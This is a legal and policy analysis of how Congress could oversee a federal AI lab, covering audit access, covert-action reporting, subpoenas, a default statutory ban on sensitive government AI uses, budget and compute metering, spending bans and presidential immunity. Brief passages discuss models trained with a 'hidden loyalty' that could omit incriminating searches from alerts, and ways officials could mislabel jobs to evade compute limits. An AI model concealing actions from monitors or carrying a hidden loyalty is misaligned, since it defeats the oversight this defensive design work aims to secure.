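If the auditor lost direct access, a president could delay every request until after an election. GAO can sue for withheld records, but not for those about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Congress would have to give the new auditor a continuous copy of the log and a key to the vault of model versions. A president would object that this let Congress watch confidential executive work as it happened. *Slaughter* did not decide how much executive branch information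 an independent body working for Congress may demand.

Having both auditors would be safer. An inspector general inside the lab would investigate people and make arrests, while a team at GAO would keep fingerprints of the log outside the lab and test the models. GAO would still have the evidence if the president fired the inspector general, and the inspector general would still have direct access if a court cut back GAO's. The duplication would be expensive, and it would create a second target for hackers and a second source of leaks. The design would also depend on GAO staying independent of the majority in Congress, which might want GAO to find scandals in an opposing president's lab and overlook them in a friendly one's.

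## Disclosure to Congress and approval by Congress

An auditor might report that the lab has searched a senator's records only after the search is over. Two kinds of rule would involve Congress earlier. A disclosure rule would require the president to tell Congress about certain uses of the lab before they began or soon afterwards. An approval rule would ban those uses until Congress approved them.

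Congress has mostly chosen to require disclosure of secret operations. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015), the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" but does not need their approval to begin an operation.

### How presidents report covert action

The strictest disclosure rules apply to covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets out the procedure:

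1. The president signs a finding, which states that the action supports specific foreign policy aims and is important to national security. It names every agency that will play a significant part. In an emergency the president may decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorize anything illegal or, under a rule that followed the Iran–Contra affair, anything that has already happened.
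2. The president reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts.
3. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may tell only eight people: both parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The other committee members get a general description. After 180 days the president must show them the finding or explain again why not.
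4. A president who tells nobody in advance must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and give reasons for the delay. The statute sets no deadline.

The president's signature is the most useful part of this procedure for an AI lab. Nixon's aides often passed on his wishes in conversation, which made his involvement hard to prove. If the lab could not search anyone's records without a signed finding, the president would have to take responsibility in writing, and members of both parties would see the finding.

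The eight leaders normally include four from each party, so a president can't confine the secret to allies. But the leaders may not be able to do much with what they learn. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on part of Stellarwind, George W. Bush's secret surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice president by hand that he could not evaluate it without consulting staff or lawyers, and he kept a copy in a safe. Dennis Blair, Barack Obama's choice for director of national intelligence, later told senators that the programme was not covert action. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the eight-leader procedure therefore should not have applied.

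Military operations follow looser reporting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that the Pentagon does not typically give advance notice of sensitive activities that support a larger operation. Congress has also complained that the military overuses the label "operational preparation of the environment", which keeps some intelligence gathering away from the intelligence committees. The lab's duty to report, like the ban on political searches, should therefore apply no matter which department owns the lab.

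### What members can do with a secret

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their aides do. Each member can generally have only two cleared personal aides, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), and representatives' personal aides cannot see the most tightly controlled intelligence. The House intelligence committee can refuse to show its files to other representatives, offer them only a briefing, or stop them from taking notes.

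Representatives also swear not to disclose classified information unless House rules allow it, but senators take no such oath. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of both chambers from prosecution for what they reveal in a speech or hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the government could not prosecute him. The Senate can still censure a member who does this or remove them from a committee (The Intercept, 2014). A senator who learned of the search of sixty opponents could therefore expose it on the Senate floor without going to prison, but could be prosecuted for telling a reporter.

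Most members are more cautious than Gravel. Representative Eugene Vindman, a former army lawyer, read the administration's classified legal justification for its strikes on suspected drug boats. In a statement from his office, *Vindman Slams Trump Admin for Illegal Boat Strikes*, he called for a vote in Congress and the release of most of the document, but did not describe its argument.

### Late answers and refusals

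Congress had struggled to get that document. The Justice Department's written opinion on the boat strikes was dated September 5, 2025, three days after the first strike. On September 23, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker, and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, asked for the military orders behind the strikes, and on October 6 they asked for the legal opinion. By the end of October they had received neither, according to Roll Call's *SASC leaders press DOD for legal justification of boat strikes* (2025). A 2019 law already required the Pentagon to send the committee a summary of such orders every quarter, but the Pentagon had not complied.

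On October 29, officials reportedly showed the opinion to some Republican senators at a briefing to which they had not invited Democrats. The whole committee got to read it in mid-November. By then the strikes had killed 83 people, according to Senator Blumenthal's office. In December, two senior House Democrats, Raskin and Lieu (2025), called the classified memos they had been offered "entirely unpersuasive", but the strikes continued.

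Wicker faced the ten-week delay even though he belonged to the president's party and the law supported him. If the lab were conducting a secret search, members of Congress might not know which document to request.

### Making officials answer

A committee can subpoena documents or testimony, but the majority controls that power. If an official refuses to comply, the full chamber can vote to hold the official in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a House subpoena. He had left the government by then, and a president from the other party was in office. When the House held two sitting attorneys general in contempt, Eric Holder in 2012 and William Barr in 2019, the Justice Department, which they led, did not prosecute them. Each chamber can also arrest a defiant witness itself, but neither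 has done so since the 1930s.

Lawsuits to enforce congressional subpoenas are slow. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2020 that a committee acting for the House has standing to sue, but McGahn did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

Individual members have a much weaker claim to standing, as a dispute over immigration detention shows. For several years Congress had barred the Department of Homeland Security from using its annual funding to keep members out of detention facilities or to require notice of their visits. In June 2025 ICE began requiring seven days' notice anyway. Twelve House Democrats sued, and Judge Jia Cobb blocked the rule in December. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem reissued it in a memo on January 8, 2026, telling ICE to enforce it only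 with money from a different law. According to Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, members learned of the memo only when ICE turned them away from a facility in Minnesota.

Cobb rejected the accounting argument because the policy also relied on salaries and buildings that the restricted money paid for, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* explains. She blocked the rule again, and ICE has since acknowledged that members of Congress may visit without notice, according to Law & Crime.

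That victory may not last, because the government has appealed. In *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges let Cobb's order stand during the appeal, but one of them, Neomi Rao, added that the members very likely lack standing. She relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that legislators cannot sue over a loss of political power, because that power belongs to their office and not to them. In her view, Congress can't get around this with a statute that gives each member a personal right to inspect. The other two judges did not address standing. The court scheduled argument for November 3, according to The Dispute Index's *Neguse v. ICE* (2026).

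If Rao is right, a statute that let any member of Congress sue for the lab's usage log would fail. Congress could instead give each chamber the right to sue, but a minority party could not win the vote to use it.

Senators can also use nominations as leverage. A hold, which is one senator's objection, makes the Senate spend scarce debating time on a nominee it would otherwise approve quickly. Holds have mattered less for lower-ranking posts since 2025, when Republicans changed the rules to let the Senate confirm many such nominees in one vote. A majority still has real leverage if it refuses to confirm a new lab director until the White House hands over documents, provided the statute also restricts acting directors.

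### Reports sent by the AI system itself

Each of these methods starts with a request that officials can ignore. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI systems could instead send designated committees live updates, report misconduct on their own, or comply with subpoenas automatically.

Software at the lab could alert a congressional committee whenever someone searched the records of a candidate, a member of Congress or a journalist. The program sending the alerts should be separate from the AI model, because a model with a hidden loyalty could leave out the searches that mattered. The alerts would have to be accurate. If the lab ran a million queries a day and the program wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the committee would get 100 false alerts a day, which a small staff could check. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, the committee would get 10,000 a day, too many for that staff to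 check.

An alert could also damage a legitimate investigation. If the FBI suspected a senator of taking bribes, a friendly committee chair who received the alert could warn the senator. Each alert should therefore leave out the contents of the file and go to the senior members of both parties, except anyone the search concerns. These limits would make a warning easier to trace but would not prevent one.

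Automatic compliance with subpoenas is harder to justify, because presidents may have valid reasons to keep some advice confidential. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court noted that Congress and presidents have usually settled such disputes by bargaining. As a compromise, the lab could immediately send the committee an encrypted copy of the requested records. A court would release the key after ten days unless a judge had accepted the president's objection. Delay now favours the president, but under this rule the president would have to go to court quickly. No court has ruled on an arrangement like this.

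### Why a committee cannot hold the veto

Even with prompt disclosure, the president still decides how the lab is used. Congress cannot change that by letting the intelligence committees veto a proposed use, because the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but a statute let either chamber of Congress cancel the suspension, and the House did so. The Supreme Court held the House's vote unconstitutional. A vote that changes the legal rights of people outside Congress is lawmaking, so both chambers must pass it and the president must have a chance to veto it.

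*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) also bars Congress from giving executive work to officials it can remove. The ruling struck down the part of a law that let the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, decide how much to cut from each federal programme to meet a deficit target. The office could therefore advise Congress on the lab's models but could not decide which ones the government may use.

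Events in 2026 show the problem *Chadha* leaves. The House passed a resolution against Trump's war with Iran, but in a form that would have had no legal force even if the Senate had agreed. A separate Senate measure would have had legal force, but Trump could have vetoed it, as Common Dreams' *Senate Dems Demand Release of Legal Opinion Behind Trump Lie* explains.

A default ban works better because it stays in place when Congress does nothing. Suppose the president may use the lab for criminal investigations unless Congress objects. Congress would have to pass a law to stop it, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If a statute bans that use until another statute allows it, a bare majority in either chamber can keep the ban. So can 41 senators, as long as the Senate keeps the filibuster.

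### O'Keefe's default ban

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposed a ban of this kind for the government's riskiest uses of AI. It would work as follows:

1. Congress lists the "Protected Use Cases", the areas of government most open to abuse. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
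2. A statute prohibits AI in these areas by default. It exempts development and testing, along with some low-risk systems, such as narrow tools that would not displace many civil servants.
3. Congress funds prototypes generously, so that companies take part even though it may reject the result. Agencies brief the committees and ask which tests they want.
4. The president submits a detailed proposal. It describes the models, safeguards and test results, and specifies who may use the system, for what purposes, how Congress will monitor it and which later changes are allowed.
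5. After negotiations, Congress votes on an ordinary bill to permit that system. The bill can set an expiry date, limit the scale of use, or cancel the approval if officials break any condition.
6. Federal employees who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties. So do companies that wilfully help them.

O'Keefe compares congressional approval of an AI system to Senate confirmation. The Senate examines a nominee to head a department because that person would have a lot of power, and an AI system that did most of the department's work would deserve similar scrutiny. Congress can't foresee every design choice, but it can judge a finished system, much as senators judge a nominee's record and character.

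The exemption for testing is a weak point at a federal AI lab. Someone who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in a system would do it during development, before Congress saw the system. An aide could also describe the search of sixty opponents as a test. The statute should therefore limit tests to invented records or volunteers' records.

The penalties also have a weakness, since the Justice Department might decline to prosecute and the president could pardon offenders. A company that supplied the lab might still fear the penalties, because it could not be sure of a pardon.

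### Whether Congress could do the job

Congress struggles to pass its annual budget, so it might take years to approve a good system. It could attach approvals to the defence and intelligence bills, which Forethought notes it has to pass every year, but a bad approval could go unnoticed in such large bills. It could also guarantee each proposal a vote within 60 days, but if that guarantee overrode the filibuster, 41 senators could no longer block an approval. For the few uses on O'Keefe's list, delay seems less risky than a bad approval, because human investigators and prosecutors could keep doing the work in the meantime.

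Congress also lacks the expertise to judge such systems. From 1972 to 1995 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports. Briefings from AI companies now fill much of the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, with technical experts, secure computers and separate staffs for the majority and minority parties. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have its own experts to challenge a favourable report.

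The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is about twice what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together spent on lobbying last year, but trivial compared with the cost of a frontier AI lab. Politics is a greater obstacle than money, because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

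Secrecy is harder to overcome. If the president classified a proposal, most representatives would have to vote without an aide who could read all of it. CAIRO's cleared experts could brief the representatives, but voters still could not tell what their representatives had approved. The statute could require Congress to state publicly, with every approval, who may use the system, whose records they may use it on, and for what purposes, even if the system's technical details stayed secret.

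### What changes in January 2027

A president whose party controls Congress might win approval for a dangerous system without much scrutiny. A later Congress could not easily cancel that approval, because the president would veto the repeal. Each approval should therefore expire a few months after a new Congress meets, so that the president has to ask again.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, when their committee chairs will be able to subpoena officials. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) reports that they intend to investigate the president's business interests and the administration's links to the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Robert Garcia, who is likely to lead the House Oversight Committee, told the administration to "LAWYER UP." National Journal's *Democrats lay groundwork for a firehose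 of legislative and investigative efforts* (2026) also predicts attempts to impeach cabinet members.

If a federal AI lab existed, the new majority could demand its logs, hold public hearings and reject a nominee to run it. But the Justice Department would still decide whether to prosecute an official who ignored a subpoena. Congress also could not enact O'Keefe's ban without Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and NPR expects little major legislation.

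Oversight that depends on divided government comes late. Each of the last five presidents, from Bill Clinton to Joe Biden, first took office with his party in control of both chambers, though two of them needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. A new president therefore usually has about two years before facing an opposition majority, which could be enough to install compliant officials and train a hidden loyalty into a model. The party campaign would also end before the Congress it helped to elect met. An opposition majority also has reasons to exaggerate, so it might attack legitimate uses of the lab along with improper ones.

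A president's own party sometimes insists on disclosure. In November 2025 a Republican Congress voted almost unanimously to make the Justice Department release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, though Democrats say the department still withheld many of them. But the public was intensely interested in Epstein, and it could take no interest in a secret search until someone revealed it.

### The search of sixty opponents under both rules

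Under current law, Congress would probably hear nothing about the search of sixty opponents. The search isn't covert action, because it targets people inside the United States, and the definition also excludes traditional law enforcement and counterintelligence. The covert-action statute's ban on operations meant to influence American politics applies only to covert action. Intelligence agencies must report significant activities directed by the president, so if the lab belonged to one, it might have to report the search. But the agency decides what is significant and then generally has 14 days to report it, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A lab in the Commerce Department might not have to report the search at all.

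With automatic alerts, senior members of both parties could learn of the search within minutes. They would probably be too late to stop it, but one of them could describe it on the floor of the House or Senate before prosecutors had used the results. An opposition member could do this even if the president's party controlled Congress, but could not then subpoena the chief of staff.

An approval rule would take effect earlier. O'Keefe's example of a system that should need approval is one that searches many agencies' combined records for crimes. If Congress had not approved such a system, the engineer who ran the search would be committing a crime and would have a good reason to refuse. If Congress had approved one to detect fraud, the result would depend on the conditions it had set. A rule that only career investigators could start a search, and only in a case they had already opened, would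 prevent a search based on a list of names sent by the White House.

The neutral-sounding audit rule would be harder for Congress to catch. A monthly report to Congress might list a new rule about late filings and out-of-state donations, and few members would ask about it. CAIRO could run the audit rule itself and find that 450 of the 500 organisations the rule selected opposed the president, but it would need tax records that generally only Congress's tax committees can demand.

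O'Keefe's list of protected uses covers criminal investigations but not civil tax audits, so approval would help only if Congress added them. Congress could then approve a system for writing audit rules and allow only named IRS employees to use it. An aide who asked the system for ten thousand rules and chose one would break the law by logging in, and nobody would have to prove why the aide preferred that rule.

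## Budget limits and spending conditions

Congress can also limit a federal AI lab through its budget. People who propose a fixed budget for such a lab may mean a guaranteed sum, which would stop a president from withholding money until the lab's staff obeyed. They may also mean a cap, which would limit how large the lab could grow, or a condition that would forbid spending on a named purpose, such as searching the records of the president's opponents.

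All three rest on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which lets officials take money from the Treasury only under a law Congress has passed. The clause has no penalties of its own, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains that Congress enforces it through general statutes on how agencies receive and spend money.

### Guaranteeing the money

Congress funds most agencies a year at a time, but it can also provide standing funding, which continues without an annual vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, for example, draws its money from the earnings of the Federal Reserve System. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America, Limited*). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law is a valid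 appropriation if it authorizes officials to spend money from a specified public source (Stars and Stripes, *Supreme Court rejects broad challenge to consumer watchdog CFPB*, 2024). Congress could therefore fund an AI lab the same way.

The CFPB receives money from the Federal Reserve only when its director requests it. In late 2025, acting director Russell Vought declined to request any. Vought, who is also Trump's budget director, had said publicly that he wanted to close the bureau. The Justice Department advised him that the Federal Reserve had no "earnings" to share while its interest costs exceeded its income. They had done so since 2022, but the Federal Reserve had continued to fund the bureau.

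Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the theory in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025). She found that the coming shortfall was "the intended result of the defendants' own actions" and would violate her earlier order to keep the bureau running. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules* (2026) reported that Vought then requested $145 million and that a second ruling, in California, also went against him. In September 2026, a judge in Oregon became the third to reject the funding halt, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026). By then the administration had suspended the policy, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

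A lab's statute could avoid this problem by having the Treasury transfer the money on a fixed date, without waiting for a request. Standing funding made sense for agencies that Congress wanted to keep at a distance from the president. But after *Slaughter*, the president controls the lab's director, so guaranteed money would mostly free the president from Congress. Congress could end the funding only by passing a new law, which the president could veto.

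It would be better to make the lab's own funding expire every year and guarantee the budgets of its overseers, including its inspector general, GAO's technical team and the court staff who handle search orders. The White House has already tried to defund the inspectors general's council.

### When a president refuses to spend

A president may also withhold money that Congress has appropriated, which is called impoundment. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows this only within limits. A president can delay spending for reasons such as saving money through greater efficiency, but not because of a disagreement over policy. To cancel spending altogether, the president must follow these steps, which the D.C. Circuit's *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025) sets out:

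1. The president sends both chambers a special message that states the amount, the programmes affected, the reasons and the likely effects.
2. The president may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request.
3. Unless Congress passes a bill cancelling the money in that time, the president must release it.
4. If the president does not, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, may explain the problem to Congress, wait 25 days and sue.

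Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office in January 2025. Organisations that depended on the aid sued, and a judge ordered the government to make the full appropriation for 2024 available. The D.C. Circuit threw out that part of the order in August. It agreed that the groups had standing, since they had lost money, but held that no law gave them a right to bring these claims. The court said they could not enforce the Impoundment Control Act, because Congress had given that job to the comptroller general. Relying on *Dalton v. Specter*, the shipyard case, it held that they also could not argue that the president had violated the separation of powers, because their real complaint was that he had broken a statute. A critic in Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, argues that the court has stretched *Dalton* well beyond its original meaning.

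Trump then used a pocket rescission. On August 28, 2025, he asked Congress to cancel $4 billion of the aid, which was due to expire on September 30, before the 45 days would end. A judge ordered the government to commit the funds before the deadline, but the Supreme Court suspended that order on September 26 in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The majority took the preliminary view that the Impoundment Control Act probably bars private groups from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce appropriations. It also gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs.

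Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the act disclaims any effect on "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". More than 60 lawsuits had helped Congress defeat Richard Nixon's impoundments, she wrote, so Congress had good reason to preserve such suits. The government had told the appeals court a month earlier that private groups could sue to enforce appropriations laws. I think most lawyers would say Kagan has the better reading of the text, but the majority's order controlled, and the money expired four days later.

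On September 25, 2026, Trump tried the same thing with $810 million for domestic programmes, five days before the money expired and with the House away until after the elections. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that a president may not withhold money past its expiry date unless Congress has cancelled it. The White House argues that the 1974 act allows pocket rescissions because it does not expressly ban them, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Vought called GAO "hyper partisan", but of ten recent decisions listed in GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, four found a violation, four found none and two were mixed.

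Freking (2026) reported in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, expected the courts to make the final decision. A challenge to the domestic cuts would avoid the foreign affairs argument, but private groups would still have to overcome the Court's preliminary view that they cannot sue. The comptroller general clearly can sue, but GAO has described a lawsuit as a "last resort", according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*.

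The president can influence whether the comptroller general sues without having to fire anyone. Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and the president nominates his successor, subject to Senate confirmation. Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* quotes a budget analyst who thought a Trump loyalist would probably get the job. GAO was still ruling against the president nine months later, but a loyal comptroller general could choose never to sue.

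Congress could protect the lab's auditors by giving them money that never expires, since a pocket rescission works only if the money has an expiration date. It could also state in the statute who may sue if the money does not arrive.

### Why a cap barely touches misuse

The Antideficiency Act makes a budget cap binding. It forbids federal officials to spend or commit money before Congress provides it, or to exceed the amount provided. A lab with a $5 billion appropriation could not legally sign contracts for $6 billion.

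Improper uses of an AI system would fit easily under such a cap. AI companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a little shorter than a word. Suppose the lab reviews 10,000 people and its system reads 5 million tokens of records about each. At $5 per million tokens, reading all 50 billion tokens would cost $250,000, or 0.005% of a $5 billion budget. Prices vary widely between models, but even at $50 per million tokens, the review would cost 0.05% of the budget.

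The search of sixty opponents would cost about $1,500 at the lower price. The party campaign would cost $150,000 if the system wrote to 500,000 voters in each of thirty districts and used 2,000 tokens per message. That is very little for a national campaign. The private trade would add almost nothing to the cost, because the lab would already have made the forecasts.

A budget cap could limit surveillance of the whole country. Reviewing all of the roughly 340 million Americans in the same depth would take 1.7 quadrillion tokens and cost $8.5 billion, more than the lab's entire budget. But that protection would disappear if the price of a token fell by half. A cap low enough to prevent a review of 10,000 people would also leave the lab with far too little money to build frontier AI.

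### Budgeting computing power by purpose

Congress could instead divide up the lab's computing power by allotting chip-hours to medical research, weather forecasting, fraud detection and so on. Every job would carry an account code. The software that assigns jobs to chips would deduct chip-hours from that account and refuse the job if none were left. There is some precedent for such detail, since O'Keefe notes that early Congresses decided the exact number of troops and their daily rations.

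An aide could get around this limit by labelling a search of opponents' records as fraud detection. The limit would be harder to evade if it depended on the data a search used rather than its stated purpose. The lab could keep personal records on one small group of computers and run everything else on machines with no connection to them.

Suppose each chip reads 20,000 tokens a second, and Congress allows the small group 10 chip-hours a day. The group could then review 144 people a day. That is several times the FBI's 2025 rate of searches for Americans in the Section 702 data, so the limit would leave enough capacity for ordinary investigations. A review of 10,000 people would take more than two months, which might give an auditor or a judge time to intervene. But the search of sixty opponents would still use less than half of one day's allowance.

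Metering is therefore useful against mass searches but helps very little when the target is a short list of enemies. An outside body, such as GAO, would also need to receive the readings, because anyone who could alter them could hide the use.

### Banning a purpose

A spending condition can be much more precise than a budget limit. The Purpose Statute already requires agencies to spend money only on the "objects for which the appropriations were made", as the Congressional Research Service explains, and Congress often adds specific bans. In an AI lab's appropriation, Congress could bar anyone from spending federal money to search a person's records because of their politics.

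The Antideficiency Act gives such bans some force. GAO reasons that if Congress allows no money for a purpose, the amount available is zero, so any spending on it exceeds that amount. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from using its funds for bilateral dealings with China. The office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials anyway, and GAO found that it had broken the Antideficiency Act. The Justice Department had already advised that the ban unconstitutionally restricted the president's diplomacy. A president could make a similar argument about an AI lab's military and intelligence work, but it would be hard to apply to the lab's use of tax returns.

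The ban should cover money from every source, because officials may otherwise claim to be using money from a different law, as the Department of Homeland Security did with its rule on detention visits. An aide at the lab could also argue that one more query costs almost nothing because the chips are already running, so the statute should count any use of the lab's computers or staff as spending.

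### Iran–Contra

The Reagan administration tested how far officials could go to get around a spending ban. Between 1982 and 1984 Congress passed several restrictions, known as the Boland Amendments, on support for the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The strictest version barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support the contras' military operations.

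The CIA largely withdrew, though some of its officers kept helping. Oliver North, a National Security Council staff member, took over and found other money. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, and private donors also contributed. North's associates passed on nearly $4 million of the profits from secretly selling American missiles to Iran. The administration's defenders argued that the council's staff was not an intelligence agency and that the ban did not apply to foreign or private money.

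The operation continued for about two years and came to light in late 1986, after Nicaraguan forces shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. The Boland Amendments carried no criminal penalties, so prosecutors relied mainly on other charges, such as obstructing Congress and destroying documents. North and his superior, John Poindexter, were found guilty, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because the two had testified to Congress under a promise of immunity.

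An AI lab would make this kind of evasion easier. North needed pilots, planes, weapons and tens of millions of dollars. A presidential aide with a copy of the model could run the party campaign on rented computers for the price of a house, which a donor could pay. A ban should therefore explicitly cover the model and the government's data as well as federal money, and apply to anyone who uses them.

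### Money from customers

A lab that sold access to its models might not need money from Congress. If it earned $8 billion a year and kept the revenue, it would continue operating even if Congress cut its appropriation to zero.

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires an official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deducting anything. GAO has explained that this is because an appropriation also sets the size of a programme, and an agency could exceed that size if it were free to spend money from elsewhere. The lab would therefore have to deposit its $8 billion in the Treasury and ask Congress for permission to spend it.

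Congress can make exceptions that let an agency keep money it collects. In 2022 GAO found that the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams and canals, could keep certain payments from its water customers because a statute allowed it. The lab's supporters would probably ask for a similar exception, so that customers rather than taxpayers paid for new chips. Congress could let the lab keep a fixed amount each year and apply every spending condition to that money.

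Officials may also try to avoid receiving the money. An earlier GAO decision describes a Maritime Administration lawyer who argued that the rule would not cover a settlement held in an outside escrow account, even though the agency could draw on it. At an AI lab, a customer might provide chips or electricity instead of money, or give money to a friendly foundation. The statute should treat all of these as receipts.

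The lab's legal form also matters. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation, pays for its power system by selling electricity. If the government took control of an existing AI company and kept it as a corporation, the company's revenue might never reach an official required to deposit it in the Treasury. Congress would have to expressly extend the receipts rule to the company.

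### Who could sue, and who would be liable

Spending disputes are often hard to get before a judge. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes the field as frequently exempt from judicial review. In 2019 the Supreme Court let Trump keep using military money for a border wall because the groups that objected probably had no right to sue, and the case ended without a final ruling after Joe Biden took office. But the D.C. Circuit left room for suits that allege a breach of a "clear and mandatory statutory prohibition", and a ban on political searches could qualify.

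People facing prosecution have a better way to enforce a spending ban. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court considered a law that barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. It held that defendants who had fully complied with those state laws could ask a judge to halt their prosecutions. If Congress banned spending on any prosecution that began with a political search, one of the sixty opponents could use the same defence, assuming they could learn of the search from the usage log.

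The party campaign would also fall under the ban on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" in annual spending laws. In 2015 GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this ban with a social media message that cost very little, because people could not tell it came from the agency. The ban would be harder to apply to the neutral-looking audit rule, because someone would still have to prove why the aide chose it.

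Congress could forbid spending federal money to train a hidden loyalty into a model. Every engineer who helped to train one would then violate the ban, because federal money pays their salaries. An auditor would have to discover the loyalty before the ban could be enforced. Spending law mostly doesn't cover the private trade, because the relative would be investing personal money and the lab had a good reason to make the forecast behind the trade.

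An official who knowingly and wilfully breaks the Antideficiency Act can face a $5,000 fine and two years in prison. Even without intent, the official can lose pay or be dismissed, and officials who certify improper payments may have to repay them personally. O'Keefe uses the act as a model for the penalties in the proposed default ban on sensitive government AI. But no one appears ever to have been prosecuted under the act, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

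The Antideficiency Act might also not cover the person most responsible. Congress wrote it for officials who make or authorise payments, and an aide who types sixty names into a system the government has already paid for may have done neither. The same could be true of the engineer who agreed to run the search. To make them liable, Congress would have to penalise the query itself.

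## Criminal law and the ban on partisan use of federal resources

Congress could make it a crime to type the sixty names into the lab's system. Prosecutors could then charge the engineer and the aide, but probably not the president who gave the order, because the Supreme Court has given former presidents broad immunity for what they did in office.

### What *Trump v. United States* decided

In August 2023 a grand jury indicted Donald Trump, who was then out of office, for trying to overturn the 2020 election. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a former president's protection depends on the kind of act:

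1. Core powers. Immunity is absolute when the Constitution gives a power to the president alone, such as the power to pardon offenders, fire executive officials or recognise foreign governments. Congress can't make it a crime to use such a power, and courts can't examine how a president used it.
2. Other official acts. A former president is at least presumptively immune. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that the charge would pose no "dangers of intrusion on the authority and functions of the Executive Branch". The Court left open whether this immunity is absolute too.
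3. Unofficial acts. A former president has no immunity.

Official acts include anything "not manifestly or palpably beyond" a president's authority. When judges decide whether an act was official, they may not ask why the president acted or call the act unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a generally applicable law. Trump had pressed the acting attorney general to open election fraud investigations that prosecutors called shams. The majority found Trump absolutely immune for those conversations, even if the investigations were shams, because the executive branch alone decides whom to investigate.

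Prosecutors also can't use immune acts as evidence of another crime. In a bribery case, they may show what the president took and use the public record to show that the president did the favour. They may not use testimony or private records from the president or advisers that probe the official act itself. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined most of the opinion, objected that excluding any mention of the official act would hamstring the prosecution. A former president's lawyers would probably cite this rule to try to keep an AI lab's usage log from the jury. Prosecutors could answer that the log belongs to an agency and is not a private record.

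The courts never settled where official acts end in this case. The special counsel, Jack Smith, rewrote the indictment to remove the conversations with the Justice Department, then dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election, because the department doesn't prosecute sitting presidents.

Most later argument has concerned Trump's New York conviction for falsifying business records to hide a hush-money payment. Jurors heard testimony from a former White House aide, which Trump says was evidence of official acts and tainted the verdict. In November 2025 a federal appeals court told Judge Alvin Hellerstein to reconsider whether to take over the case, partly because he hadn't considered that question, according to Good Morning America's *Appeals court revives Trump's effort*. Hellerstein refused again in August 2026. He wrote that "there is no way" discussions of hush money could be an official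 act, as Axios' *Trump loses longshot bid to erase hush money conviction* (2026) reported. He also ruled that Trump had asked too late, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows ‘powerful appeal’ after another federal court rejects hush money case* (2026). Trump appealed, and a separate appeal is pending in the state courts. Paying to hide an affair is an easy case, so it offers little guidance on orders to a federal agency.

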